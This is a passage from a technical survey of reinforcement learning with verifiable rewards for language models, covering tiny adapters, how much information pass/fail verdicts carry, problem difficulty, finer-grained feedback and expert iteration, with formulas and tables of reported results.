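Morris and colleagues give two scores for the untrained 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, 76% in their text and 88.2% in their results table, and do not explain the difference. Training 13 parameters raises the score by 15 percentage points from the first baseline but only about 3 from the second. The supervised scores of 83% and 84% are below the second baseline.

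The table below gives percentage scores on six tests from a second set of runs, which used 8,523 harder problems with eight attempts at each.

| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

On average, training 13 parameters recovers about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 recovers 87%. On AIME, which has only 30 problems, the difference between training 13 parameters and full fine-tuning is about one problem.

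The baseline in this table may belong to a different model. Morris and colleagues took the first and last rows from an earlier project, SimpleRL-Zoo. Kulkarni and colleagues describe that project as applying GRPO to base models, which have had no instruction tuning. When they tested the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 88.0% on GSM8K and 64.0% on MATH-500, almost exactly the table's figures for the Instruct version. If the first row does describe the base model, some of the apparent gain from 13 parameters comes from instruction tuning.

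### Where tiny adapters fail

Kulkarni and colleagues tested TinyLoRA with GRPO on ten models. Their version shares one set of trainable parameters across the whole network and fixes the learning rate by a rule, so it is not an exact replication. On Qwen2.5-7B, training a few parameters achieved much of the gain of a full-sized LoRA adapter. On Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, training up to four parameters changed accuracy by at most 1.9 points on GSM8K or MATH-500. Accuracy on the two Qwen Instruct models changed by at most 1.2 points, whereas Morris and colleagues had reported a 4% gain from a single parameter on the larger one.

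Low pass rates do not fully explain the Llama and Mistral results, because a rank-32 LoRA adapter trained with the same GRPO recipe raised both models' GSM8K scores by about 19 points. The verdicts contained enough information for a large improvement, but a handful of random sliders could not produce it. Morris and colleagues had already found that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many parameters as Llama to reach the same performance.

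Kulkarni and colleagues also tested more directly how little information training needs. They replaced GRPO with LlMBO, a search method that never uses individual verdicts. It tries one setting of the parameters on 256 problems, records how many attempts pass, and uses all the counts so far to choose the next setting. A count from 0 to 256 carries at most about 8 bits, so a typical run of about 123,000 attempts supplied fewer than 4,000 bits. With four parameters on Qwen2.5-7B, LlMBO raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 10.3 points, compared with 6.9 for GRPO.

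Those gains are for answers the model sampled at random from its probabilities. When it always took the most probable token, GRPO's gain with four parameters fell to about 2 points on MATH-500, and the GSM8K score did not improve. This suggests that training mostly made the model more consistent in giving answers it already favoured.

Small adapters have also done badly on models that can already reason well. In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions. Across six sets of mathematics problems, a rank-1 adapter averaged 40.5%, the same as the starting model. A rank-32 adapter averaged 42.5% and full fine-tuning 44.9%. They conclude that RLVR needs a minimum number of trainable parameters.

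Their results do not isolate the effect of storage capacity, however. They used the same learning rate for every method in the main comparison, but Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best at about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. One of their rank-32 variants, PiSSA, differs from ordinary LoRA only in its starting values, yet its accuracy collapsed to 0.2%. An adapter with ample capacity can evidently still fail to train. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) similarly attributes conflicting results about LoRA to the combination of batch size, learning-rate schedule and training length, rather than to a single rank threshold.

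Harder tasks may still need larger updates. *StAR* (2026) trains models to find the part of an image that a question refers to, and raising the rank from 16 to 64 helped more on the harder questions.

### What a small update can show

A small update fits the prediction from counting bits, but the update would also be small if the model already had the skill, just as a page number is enough to find a long proof that is already in a book. The 208 bits describe only how the trained model differs from the original, whose billions of parameters stay in place.

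Morris and colleagues lean towards this explanation, suggesting that the model may already have the knowledge and need only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. They also acknowledge that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems, which would help to explain why Qwen needs fewer parameters than Llama. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds evidence that the change is small. Its experiments used distillation on only 100 problems to copy the effect of reinforcement learning into rank-32 adapters, and the copies matched the original's accuracy on MATH-500 and GSM8K for all four pairs of models tested.

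Beren claims that reinforcement learning can succeed only where the necessary change to the base model takes only a few bits. Learning a language from scratch would take far too many. These experiments don't test that limit because they all start from models that already solve some of the problems.

A small update does give a guarantee about new problems. If someone can describe an update in a few bits, there are few possible updates of that size, so it is unlikely that one of them scores well on a large training set by luck. Zhu and colleagues turned this idea into a lower bound for RLVR. Leaving out a small correction for the randomness of sampled responses, it is

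$$\text{true accuracy} \;\ge\; \text{training accuracy} - \sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where *C* is the compressed size of the update in bits, *m* is the number of training problems, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With 500,000 problems and a penalty of 10 percentage points, *C* can be about 14,000 bits, or 1.8 kilobytes. In a companion post, *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, the same researchers note that the smallest ordinary LoRA adapter for a 4-billion-parameter model is more than 500 times too large.

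Their student models meet this budget by rounding each TinyLoRA parameter to one of five levels, which takes about 2.3 bits. They trained Qwen3.5-4B this way on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the base model's measured accuracy and 6–11% below the student's. Training the adapter directly on verdicts, without a teacher, lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 15% on average.

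For the 13-parameter adapter, with 208 bits, 7,500 problems and 95% confidence, the same formula gives a penalty of roughly 10 points. If the model scored 91% on its training problems, its accuracy on new problems of the same kind would be at least about 81%. That would show an improvement over a baseline of 76%, but not over 88.2%.

The guarantee requires the base model to be independent of the training problems. If Qwen's pre-training data included some of them, the short update could be eliciting memorised answers, and the formula would no longer apply. The guarantee also covers only new problems drawn from the same source as the training set.

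Zhu and colleagues interpret their bounds as evidence that training gave the base model new capabilities. The bounds support higher accuracy on unseen problems, but they would be just as high if training had made an existing skill more reliable. They also depend only on the size of the finished update, not on how much information training needed to find it. The teacher trained with a rank-64 adapter and no limit on its size, and only the student had to fit into a few kilobytes.

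## How problem difficulty and finer feedback change the yield

GRPO gets no information from a group whose attempts all pass or all fail, so it loses more information at very low and very high pass rates than the entropy formula suggests. If each attempt at a problem passes with probability *p*, the probability that all *G* attempts in a group fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*G*</sup>. For *p* = 0.01 and *G* = 16, this is about 85%.

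An ideal learner would still learn something from those sixteen fails, although GRPO does not. Each fail has a surprise of 0.0145 bits, so together they carry 0.23 bits of evidence that the problem is hard.

Problems that the model nearly always solves cause the same trouble in reverse. At a pass rate of 0.99, all sixteen attempts pass 85% of the time. Counting both cases, the probability that a group gives any gradient is

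$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Pass rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 7.7% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.001 or 0.999 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |

*Knapsack RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many attempts a model needs to produce both a pass and a fail on a problem. The average is three at a pass rate of 0.5 and 100 at 0.01. At 0.01, the model needs 229 attempts for a 90% chance of producing both.

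Li and colleagues also tracked wasted attempts in a real run, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 1,000 steps on about 18,000 competition problems with a group of eight attempts at each. The share of groups with no pass peaked near 95% early on. Late in the run, the share of all-pass groups had risen to 40%, while about 20% of groups still had no pass. The share of attempts that contributed to the gradient stayed below 60% throughout. Li and colleagues put that share at about 20% at the end of the run, although the all-pass and no-pass figures would leave 40%.

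### The trap at zero

Training can in principle succeed on a problem with a very low pass rate. Suk and Duan measure progress on a problem by its log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the pass rate. To a first approximation, each update adds an amount that depends on its size and on how closely it follows the direction from failures to passes. Raising the pass rate to 0.5 takes 4.6 units of log-odds from 0.01 and 6.9 from 0.001, so a starting rate ten times lower increases the distance by only half. But the training program has to estimate the right direction from passes it has sampled. At a pass rate of zero there are none, and the log-odds are minus infinity, so Suk and Duan's guarantee of convergence requires a starting pass rate above zero.

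A language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so a pass rate of exactly zero is rare. But a pass rate of one in a trillion has the same effect as zero, because the run will end before a pass appears.

When every attempt fails, reweighting the attempts cannot help, because any rule that weights them by verdict treats them all the same. GRPO subtracts the average reward, so every attempt scores zero. A fixed baseline would give each failure a negative score and push the model away from that response, but the freed probability would spread over all the other responses, nearly all of which are also wrong. Eliminating wrong answers this way works in a guessing game with 1,024 answers, but there are far too many possible programs or proofs for it to be useful there.

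Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied the trap with a graph puzzle. The model gets a list of the graph's connections and must give the path from the central node to a named end point. In the harder version, ten branches leave the centre, each ten nodes long. Prakash and Buvanesh trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on this version with four methods: a plain variant of GRPO, two methods that score intermediate steps, and one that rewards at least one success among several attempts. The model never solved the puzzle during training with any of them. On an easier version, with three branches of three nodes, the model started with a success rate of about 20% and all four methods worked.

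They then mixed in an equal number of puzzles with five branches of five nodes. With the same training algorithm, the model learned to solve the hard puzzles too. Verdicts on the easier puzzles had changed parameters that the model also uses for the harder ones, which raised the pass rate on the harder ones above zero. A model trained only on the five-branch puzzles solved about 65% of the ten-branch ones, compared with 85% for a model trained on both, so most of the improvement did not depend on verdicts on the hard puzzles.

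Easier puzzles help only if they require the same skill as the hard one. When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed in puzzles with only two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and then answer. When they mixed in puzzles with branches only two nodes long, it learned to look up the answer in the list without searching. Neither mixture helped with the hard puzzle, but combining all the versions did, so a developer may not need to know in advance which ones are useful. Prakash and Buvanesh tested one small model on one artificial task, and they leave open whether the same holds for mathematics and programming.

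### Choosing problems and spending attempts

A training program can drop groups whose verdicts are all identical, since they provide no gradient. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, generates attempts at more problems than it needs, discards these groups, and keeps drawing problems until the batch is full. The benefit comes from the groups that replace the discarded ones. Qwen2.5-32B scored 42% on AIME 2024 before the developers added this step and 50% after. It was the last of five changes that together raised the score from 30%, and it brought the largest gain, although the gain from each change might have been different if they had been added in another order.

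A count of training steps leaves out the computation used for the extra attempts. The developers reply that the few longest responses take up most of the generation time anyway, and that their run reached the same performance sooner with the filter. But *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that, with groups of eight, the filter increased computation without improving accuracy. The paper attributes this to filtering, which it says can remove a problem's correct responses and leave only inferior ones to compare. DAPO's rule keeps or drops whole groups, so this test may have used a different filter.

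Filtering also gets little information out of the hardest problems. At a pass rate of 0.01 and sixteen attempts per group, it keeps about one group in seven, so each kept group takes about 108 attempts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that a fixed group size makes filtering discard hard problems nearly every time, which concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty.

The *Knapsack RL* method gives hard problems more attempts without increasing the total. Each training step has 2,048 attempts to divide among 256 problems. The program estimates each problem's pass rate from the previous pass through the data, then chooses the allocation that maximises the sum, over all problems, of

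$$\left[1 - p^N - (1-p)^N\right] \cdot p(1-p)^2$$

where *N* is the number of attempts at that problem. The first factor is the probability of a mixed group. The second approximates how much one update would raise the pass rate. Li and colleagues call the second factor information gain, but it is not a number of bits. It peaks at a pass rate of one third, whereas the entropy of a verdict peaks at one half, so it favours somewhat harder problems.

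Some problems received up to 93 attempts, and the share of attempts that contributed to the gradient rose by 20–40%. Li and colleagues report average gains over GRPO of 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points for four models on mathematics and science tests. For one of these models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the gain calculated from the individual test scores is 0.5 points, not the reported 2.7.

Extra attempts did little for problems with a pass rate of zero. The formula assigns these problems no value, so they get only the attempts left over from other problems. After training, 3,596 problems still had no passing attempt, compared with 3,793 under equal allocation.

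A program that generates problems can also adjust their difficulty. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) introduces 400 such programs, called environments. In one, the model sorts a list, which gets longer at higher levels. Training starts at the lowest level, and whenever the model gets at least 90% of attempts right at the current top level, the environment adds a harder one. It drops the easiest levels once the range becomes too wide. Training doesn't run out of problems because the environments keep generating new ones.

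In the tests on single environments, a fixed range of easy problems eventually produced no mixed groups because the model had mastered every problem. A very wide fixed range kept producing some mixed groups, but most of its problems were the wrong difficulty. Zeng and colleagues then trained four models on 256 environments at once, and adaptive difficulty beat a fixed range for every model. After 400 steps, the highest difficulty level reached ranged from 0 to 12 across environments, so a developer would struggle to set the levels by hand.

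Their largest experiment started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of RLVR. Another 1,100 GPU-hours on the adaptive environments raised its average on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the original training for 3,600 GPU-hours instead raised it by 0.49 points. The two runs used different problems as well as different ways of setting difficulty, so the larger gain cannot be attributed to adaptation alone.

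Even a mixed group can teach the wrong lesson about rare solutions. Suppose half of the model's attempts at a problem pass, but one correct approach appears in only 2% of attempts. *F-GRPO* gives the probability that a group has both passes and fails yet misses the rare approach:

$$(1-\tau)^G - (p-\tau)^G - (1-p)^G$$

where τ is the probability of the rare approach, here 0.02. This comes to 48% for a group of two, 84% for eight and 52% for 32. In such a group, GRPO makes the common correct approaches more likely. Probabilities must add up to one, so the rare approach can become less likely although it is correct.

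F-GRPO reduces the damage by multiplying every advantage in a group by (1 − *s*)<sup>γ</sup>, where *s* is the share of attempts that passed and γ is usually 0.5. A group with seven passes out of eight keeps 35% of its weight, and a group with one pass keeps 94%. The related *Learning from Hard Prompts* instead amplifies the rare correct responses to hard problems that remain after DAPO's filter.

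With eight attempts per problem on Qwen2.5-7B, F-GRPO raised average pass@256 (the probability that at least one of 256 attempts is correct) on mathematics from 64.1% under ordinary GRPO to 70.3%. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 37.3% to 38.6%. Ordinary GRPO needed 32 attempts per problem to reach a similar pass@256. Much of this gain may come from smaller updates, since GRPO with a suitably lower learning rate reached 69.2%. The untrained model scored 70.5%, so F-GRPO mainly prevented training from lowering pass@256. This pattern is central to the later dispute over whether RLVR teaches anything new.

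### What finer feedback can carry

A training program can also get more information from each attempt if the verifier reports more than pass or fail. In the programming exercise, the attempt that sorted the list without removing duplicates failed only the test with a repeated number, and the one that started its running numbers at 0 failed only the test with negative numbers. Both passed two out of three tests. Reporting that share distinguishes them from a program that does not run, and listing the failed tests distinguishes them from each other. An error message could add that the second attempt returned 0 instead of −5.

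The table shows the most information each kind of feedback can carry in one report, and the main way it can mislead. It assumes 20 tests, a ten-step solution and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

| Feedback | Ceiling | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit | A near miss looks the same as nonsense |
| Share of tests passed | log₂ 21 = 4.4 bits | Rewards passing the easy tests only |
| Which tests failed | 20 bits | Makes it easier to write code that fits the tests |
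| Error message of 50 tokens | about 830 bits | May show a symptom far from the mistake |
| Pass/fail score for each step | 10 bits | The scores are often estimates |
| 101 teacher probabilities per token, stored at 16 bits each | about 1,600 bits per token | The teacher may be wrong |

Actual feedback carries far less information than these ceilings. A program that crashes on loading fails all 20 tests, and most of the wording of an error message is predictable. The teacher's probabilities provide information about the teacher, but not necessarily about what the verifier accepts.

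### Partial credit

Rewarding the share of tests passed can help a model learn from problems it never fully solves, where a pass/fail reward is always zero. For *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming language for puzzles in which a small factory sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The language was new, so the model could not have seen solutions in pre-training. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved nothing even with 128 attempts at each, and GRPO with a pass/fail reward made no progress.

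Rewarding the share of tests passed taught the model to earn partial credit, but this reward levelled off after about 100 steps, with under 0.01% of attempts passing every test. Sun and colleagues then switched the partly trained model to the pass/fail reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of attempts passed. Then the pass rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%, including on puzzles outside the training set.

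Partial credit distinguished between failing attempts when none passed, and the pass/fail reward then favoured complete solutions over programs that merely did well on the tests. The number of attempts alone could explain the long plateau. With 768 attempts per step, even a pass rate of 0.01% would give about 35 passes in 450 steps, enough for learning to begin but few enough for progress to be slow.

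Partial credit can help a weak model even when some attempts do pass. In September 2026, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They kept everything the same except the reward:

- an exact-match reward of 1 if the answer matched a reference answer word for word, and 0 otherwise;
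- a word-overlap reward between 0 and 1;
- the same word-overlap reward, with a minimum of 0.1 for a wrong answer in the correct format.

Each version had three training runs, with different random seeds, and was tested on seven sets of questions. Over the first 180 steps, which all the runs completed, the version rewarded for exact matches had the lowest exact-match score of the trained versions for every seed. Its best checkpoints answered 27.1% of test questions exactly right on average, compared with 30.5% for word overlap and 30.7% for word overlap with the minimum. The untrained model scored 9.2%.

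Jayadas and colleagues suggest that the exact-match reward produced too many groups with no pass. They used groups of five, and early in training fewer than 5% of attempts matched exactly. At a 5% pass rate, nearly four in five groups would have no pass if all questions were equally hard, and differences in difficulty would raise that share. A word-overlap reward can still rank the attempts in those groups. They did not log how often groups had identical rewards, but the exact-match runs had the smallest gradients for every seed, as this explanation predicts. Larger groups might therefore have worked as well as a finer reward.

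Most of the deficit came from unfinished attempts. On questions requiring several searches, models trained with the exact-match reward failed to complete 22.8% of attempts, compared with 12.7% for the word-overlap reward and 5.0% with the minimum reward for format. Exact match gives 0 to both unfinished attempts and wrong answers, so it doesn't reward finishing unless the answer is right.

The result is suggestive but not conclusive. With three seeds, a reward chosen in advance would come last every time by chance in about one of 27 experiments. Jayadas and colleagues also used the same questions to pick each run's best checkpoint and to report its score. When some runs continued for longer, exact match came last for only two of the three seeds. They also cite a study of larger models in which word overlap did worse than exact match because the model stopped giving answers.

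Partial credit also rewards wrong answers. If the reference answer is "Paris", the answer "Paris, Texas" gets two-thirds of the full word-overlap reward. In one set of runs, the reward with the 0.1 minimum had the highest training score of the three rewards but the lowest rate of exact matches during training. The reward can therefore rise because the formatting improves, even if the answers don't.

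### Scores for individual steps

Step-level scores show which parts of a solution helped. VinePPO, one of the methods Prakash and Buvanesh tested, gets these scores from the ordinary verifier. The current model completes the solution several times from the point just before a step and several times from the point just after it. The step's score is the change in pass rate between the two points.

The extra information comes from extra attempts. With three completions from each step, a ten-step solution needs about 30 more verdicts, and each estimated pass rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. In these experiments, a training step took roughly five times as long. The method learned in fewer training steps than plain GRPO on the easy puzzle, but on the hard puzzle every completion failed, so every solution step scored zero.

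Having another model complete the solutions avoids many of the zeros, but the model in training may still not learn to solve the puzzles. Prakash and Buvanesh used helpers that could already solve many of the hard puzzles, and 50–60% of steps then received a nonzero score. The model in training still solved none of them, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the helpers were too different from the model, because a weaker model can't necessarily build on a step from which a stronger model can recover.

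### Error messages and teachers

An ordinary policy gradient requires a numerical reward, so it cannot use an error message directly. A language model can read the message, however, and several methods use this to get a training signal. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* describes one in which the model revises its answer after a critique, and training then makes the revised answer more likely as a first attempt.

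Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the message to assign credit within the original attempt. Their method, SDPO, has the model write an attempt and collects the feedback. The same model then acts as its own teacher. It reads the problem and the feedback together, and the program computes how probable each token of the attempt would have been with that knowledge. The advantage of a token *y<sub>t</sub>* is

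$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where *f* is the feedback and *y*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub> is the attempt up to that point. In one example, the model wrote a function that lists the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the feedback was that *n* should not be included. The teacher's probabilities dropped mainly at the end of the range, where the mistake was, and hardly changed elsewhere. SDPO calculates such advantages for about 100 candidate tokens at every position, without generating any new text.

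SDPO is a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher's only information about the tests comes from the feedback. Its thousands of token-level numbers therefore cannot carry more information about the tests than the feedback did, by the data processing inequality. They can make that information far more usable, because they indicate where in the program it applies.

Hübotter and colleagues compared SDPO with an improved version of GRPO on 131 recent competition programming problems. Like a coding website, the environment reported the type of error, the line and the input that caused it. If another attempt in the group had passed, the teacher also received that solution. Qwen3-8B rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO, and SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts. Half of the tests used for the final scores had also supplied feedback in training,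 so an error message that showed an input could reveal part of the final test.

Two variations help explain the gain. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages into a single number per response, it still beat GRPO, so the content of the feedback mattered even without credit for individual tokens. They also varied the teacher's input, and error messages alone evidently did not replace a correct solution. After 60 steps, the model scored 39.9% with only error messages and test output, 42.6% with only passing solutions from the same group, and 48.3% with both.

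The passing solutions contain no outside information, since the model wrote them and the verifier supplied only a verdict. SDPO can therefore learn more from the same bits. On science questions and tool-use tasks with only pass/fail feedback, it averaged 70.2% against 66.6% for GRPO, although GRPO did better in three of the ten combinations of model and task.

*MulFeRL*, a method that trains on written critiques, compares types of feedback more directly. In its experiments, which kept the training set-up fixed, a bare verdict gave a much weaker signal than a critique that identified the error and suggested a fix.

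Reading feedback well requires a capable model. SDPO barely improved on GRPO with the smallest Qwen3 models and did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. The teacher can also drift as the model changes. When Hübotter and colleagues let it change freely, training eventually broke down and the best score was 36.1%, compared with 50.6% when they kept the teacher close to its starting point. GRPO's advantages are noisy but on average push the model toward a higher pass rate, whereas SDPO's depend on the model's own judgement of what went wrong. If the model confidently misread an error message, SDPO would train it in the wrong direction.

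A separate, stronger teacher, like the one Zhu and colleagues used with tiny adapters, adds information from its own training, so the verifier no longer limits how much the student can learn. But the student may copy the teacher's mistakes, and a developer who wants to surpass the best existing models has no stronger teacher.

Error messages can also provide a signal before the first pass. Hübotter and colleagues trained a model on one very hard programming problem at a time, where 64 ordinary attempts had less than a 3% chance of producing at least one pass. A pass/fail reward gives no signal until the model solves the problem. SDPO updated the model after every failed attempt, and the model found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed.

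## How expert iteration turns verdicts into training text

An attempt that passes is also a worked solution, so a training program can use it as example text for supervised fine-tuning. Expert iteration does this in rounds:

1. The current model writes many attempts at each problem, or a search program uses the model to look for solutions.
2. The verifier checks the attempts, and the training program discards the ones that fail.
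3. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the attempts that passed.
4. The new model writes the attempts for the next round.

Researchers call a single round of expert iteration "rejection-sampling fine-tuning." In the programming exercise, two of the eight attempts passed, so those two programs would become the training text. One of them is the program that wrongly starts its running numbers at −1000.

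### From board games to language models

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. The expert was a tree search, which simulates many continuations before picking a move. The apprentice was a neural network that learned to predict the expert's choices and then guided the next search. A search guided by a trained network won 97% of its games against the same search without one.

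Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, moved the method to Lean. Their 774-million-parameter language model attempted about 25,000 theorems from Lean's main mathematical library in each round. The training program removed duplicate proof steps from the successful searches, added the remaining steps to a set of human-written ones, and retrained the original model on the combined set. After eight rounds, the model proved 62.6% of held-out theorems with a single search per theorem, up from 56.3%. With the same computing budget, alternating search and training proved more theorems than search alone. Later provers kept the method. According to *Prover Agent* (2025), *Goedel-Prover* ran the loop on 1.64 million formal statements.

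*STaR* (the "Self-Taught Reasoner", 2022) applied the loop to reasoning in ordinary language. When the model got a problem wrong, the program showed it the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led to that answer. The answer is a label, so this added step can supply far more than the one bit in a pass/fail verdict. The loop also needs a model that sometimes succeeds unaided, and it could not get started with GPT-2, even on arithmetic.

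*Beyond Human Data* (2023) applied the loop to mathematics and programming with a method called ReST-EM. "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between filling in missing data and refitting a model to the completed data. In ReST-EM, the missing data are the successful solutions. The paper reports large gains for little computation, but also that the model can overfit.

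Current pipelines mostly combine filtering with policy gradients. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) lists Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 among the systems fine-tuned on filtered samples. *EvolveSearch* (2025) trains a model to search for information by alternating the two methods. It saves attempts from each stage of reinforcement learning, fine-tunes on the best ones, and starts the next stage from the fine-tuned model. Lambert notes that developers apply rejection sampling after instruction tuning, reinforcement learning or even RLVR, and rarely document how.

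### Where the tokens come from

The model writes each solution, and the verifier only determines whether it is kept. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on every token of a kept solution, which may be a thousand tokens long, even though the verifier supplied at most one bit about it.

Suppose a second laboratory has the same model, problem and random numbers that the first laboratory used for sampling. It can regenerate all eight programs from the exercise, token for token, so it needs only the eight verdicts to rebuild the training text.

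Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, sampled 19,200 attempts at 100 problems and fine-tuned a model on the 7,961 distinct solutions that passed. Training processed 15.9 million tokens over several passes through the data. The 19,200 pass/fail verdicts, at one bit each, would fit in 2.4 kilobytes.

Without the selection, the text would teach the model nothing on average. If π(*y*) is the probability that the policy writes the response *y*, the average direction of an update on its own unfiltered responses is

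$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = \sum_y \nabla\pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to one. Individual responses push the parameters in different directions, and the pushes cancel. Discarding the fails removes some of these pushes, and the remainder no longer cancels.

### How far a pass moves the policy

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

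$$D(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_y Q(y)\log_2\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}$$

This is the average extra surprise, in bits, of someone who expects responses from *P* when they actually come from *Q*. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

For one problem with pass rate *p*, perfect filtering turns the policy π into a new distribution, π₊. Every failing response gets probability zero. Every passing response gets π(*y*)/*p*, since the passing responses had a total probability of *p* and must now add up to one. The ratio of new to old probability is therefore 1/*p* for every response that is left, and

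$$D(\pi_+ \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_{y\ \text{passes}} \frac{\pi(y)}{p}\,\log_2\frac{1}{p} = \log_2\frac{1}{p}$$

Drawing one response from π₊ means sampling from the policy until an attempt passes, which takes 1/*p* attempts on average. At a pass rate of 1/8, filtering moves the distribution by three bits, and each kept solution takes an average of eight attempts. Each further bit doubles that average, so a ten-bit move, at a pass rate of 1/1,024, takes 1,024 attempts per kept solution.

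A shift of three bits is consistent with the limit of one bit per verdict. At a pass rate of 1/8, a pass carries three bits of surprise, but it usually comes after several predictable fails. The average verdict carries 0.54 bits, so eight carry about 4.3 bits, more than enough to account for the shift.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that π₊ is the closest distribution to the original policy among all those that always pass. Any other distribution *q* that always passes is farther away:

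$$D(q \,\|\, \pi) = \log_2\frac{1}{p} + D(q \,\|\, \pi_+)$$

For example, suppose the pass rate is 1/8 and after training the model always writes the same correct program, which it originally wrote once in 1,024 attempts. The new policy is ten bits from the old one. Three of those bits come from raising the pass rate to 1. The other seven come from dropping every other correct program, which the verdicts gave no reason to do.

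Real training rarely reaches a pass rate of 100%. Under Dymetman's formula for partial success, raising the pass rate from 1/8 to 0.9 takes a shift of at least 2.25 bits.

### Filtering as a policy gradient

Training on passes and following the policy gradient may look like different methods, but their first steps point the same way. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, give a short derivation. The pass rate is the total probability of the passing responses, so its gradient is

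$$\nabla p = \sum_{y\ \text{passes}} \nabla\pi(y) = \sum_{y\ \text{passes}} \pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = p\,g^+$$

where *g*⁺, as in Suk and Duan's formula, is the average direction over the responses that pass. The left side is the plain policy gradient with rewards of 0 and 1. Supervised fine-tuning on the kept solutions follows *g*⁺. The two differ only by the factor *p*, so filtering follows the gradient of log *p* (with the natural logarithm) instead of *p*.

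For a single problem, the factor only changes the step size, but with many problems it determines how much each one counts. The table shows the weight each method puts on raising the pass rate, for large groups of attempts.

| Method | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filtering, each problem counted equally | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
| GRPO | 10 | 2 | 10 |

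Filtering favours hard problems only if the training program gives every problem equal weight. If it instead keeps every passing solution, easy problems supply most of the text and the factor *p* applies again. In Chaudhry's mixed set, 34 of the 100 problems were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 solutions.

As Russo emphasises, the two methods match only for the first step after sampling. Filtering is a policy gradient if the program draws new attempts after every update. If the program takes many steps on the same text, the later steps pull the model towards π₊, the filtered version of the old policy. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) shows that this kind of training minimises the KL divergence from π₊ to the model, which penalises the model for missing any solution that π₊ contains.

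### What failed attempts add

A baseline gives failed attempts a negative score without changing the average direction of the update. The pushes from all responses cancel on average, so *p g*⁺ + (1 − *p*)*g*⁻ = 0, where *g*⁻ is the average push from the fails. Moving away from the fails is therefore the same, on average, as moving towards the passes.

The benefit of a baseline appears when samples are limited. If nine of ten samples pass, filtering gives the nine passes equal weight and discards the fail. Subtracting a baseline of 0.9, the pass rate, scores each pass at 0.1 and the fail at −0.9, so the fail counts as much as all nine passes together. The fail is also the most informative result, with a surprise of 3.3 bits compared with 0.15 for each pass.

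Training against failed attempts is also risky because it can keep lowering the logarithm of a response's probability without limit, whereas training on passes can raise the probability only to one. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that repeatedly training against old failures can therefore ruin a model, and that training only on passes avoids the problem.

### Whether filtering does worse

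If the two methods initially update the model in the same direction, filtering with fresh samples should perform about as well as a policy gradient. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested this on a pool of about 860,000 mathematics problems. In each round, the current model made four attempts at each of 1,024 problems. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on three mathematics tests.

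| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Filtering | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| Filtering, corrected for ageing samples | 56.1 | 27.6 |
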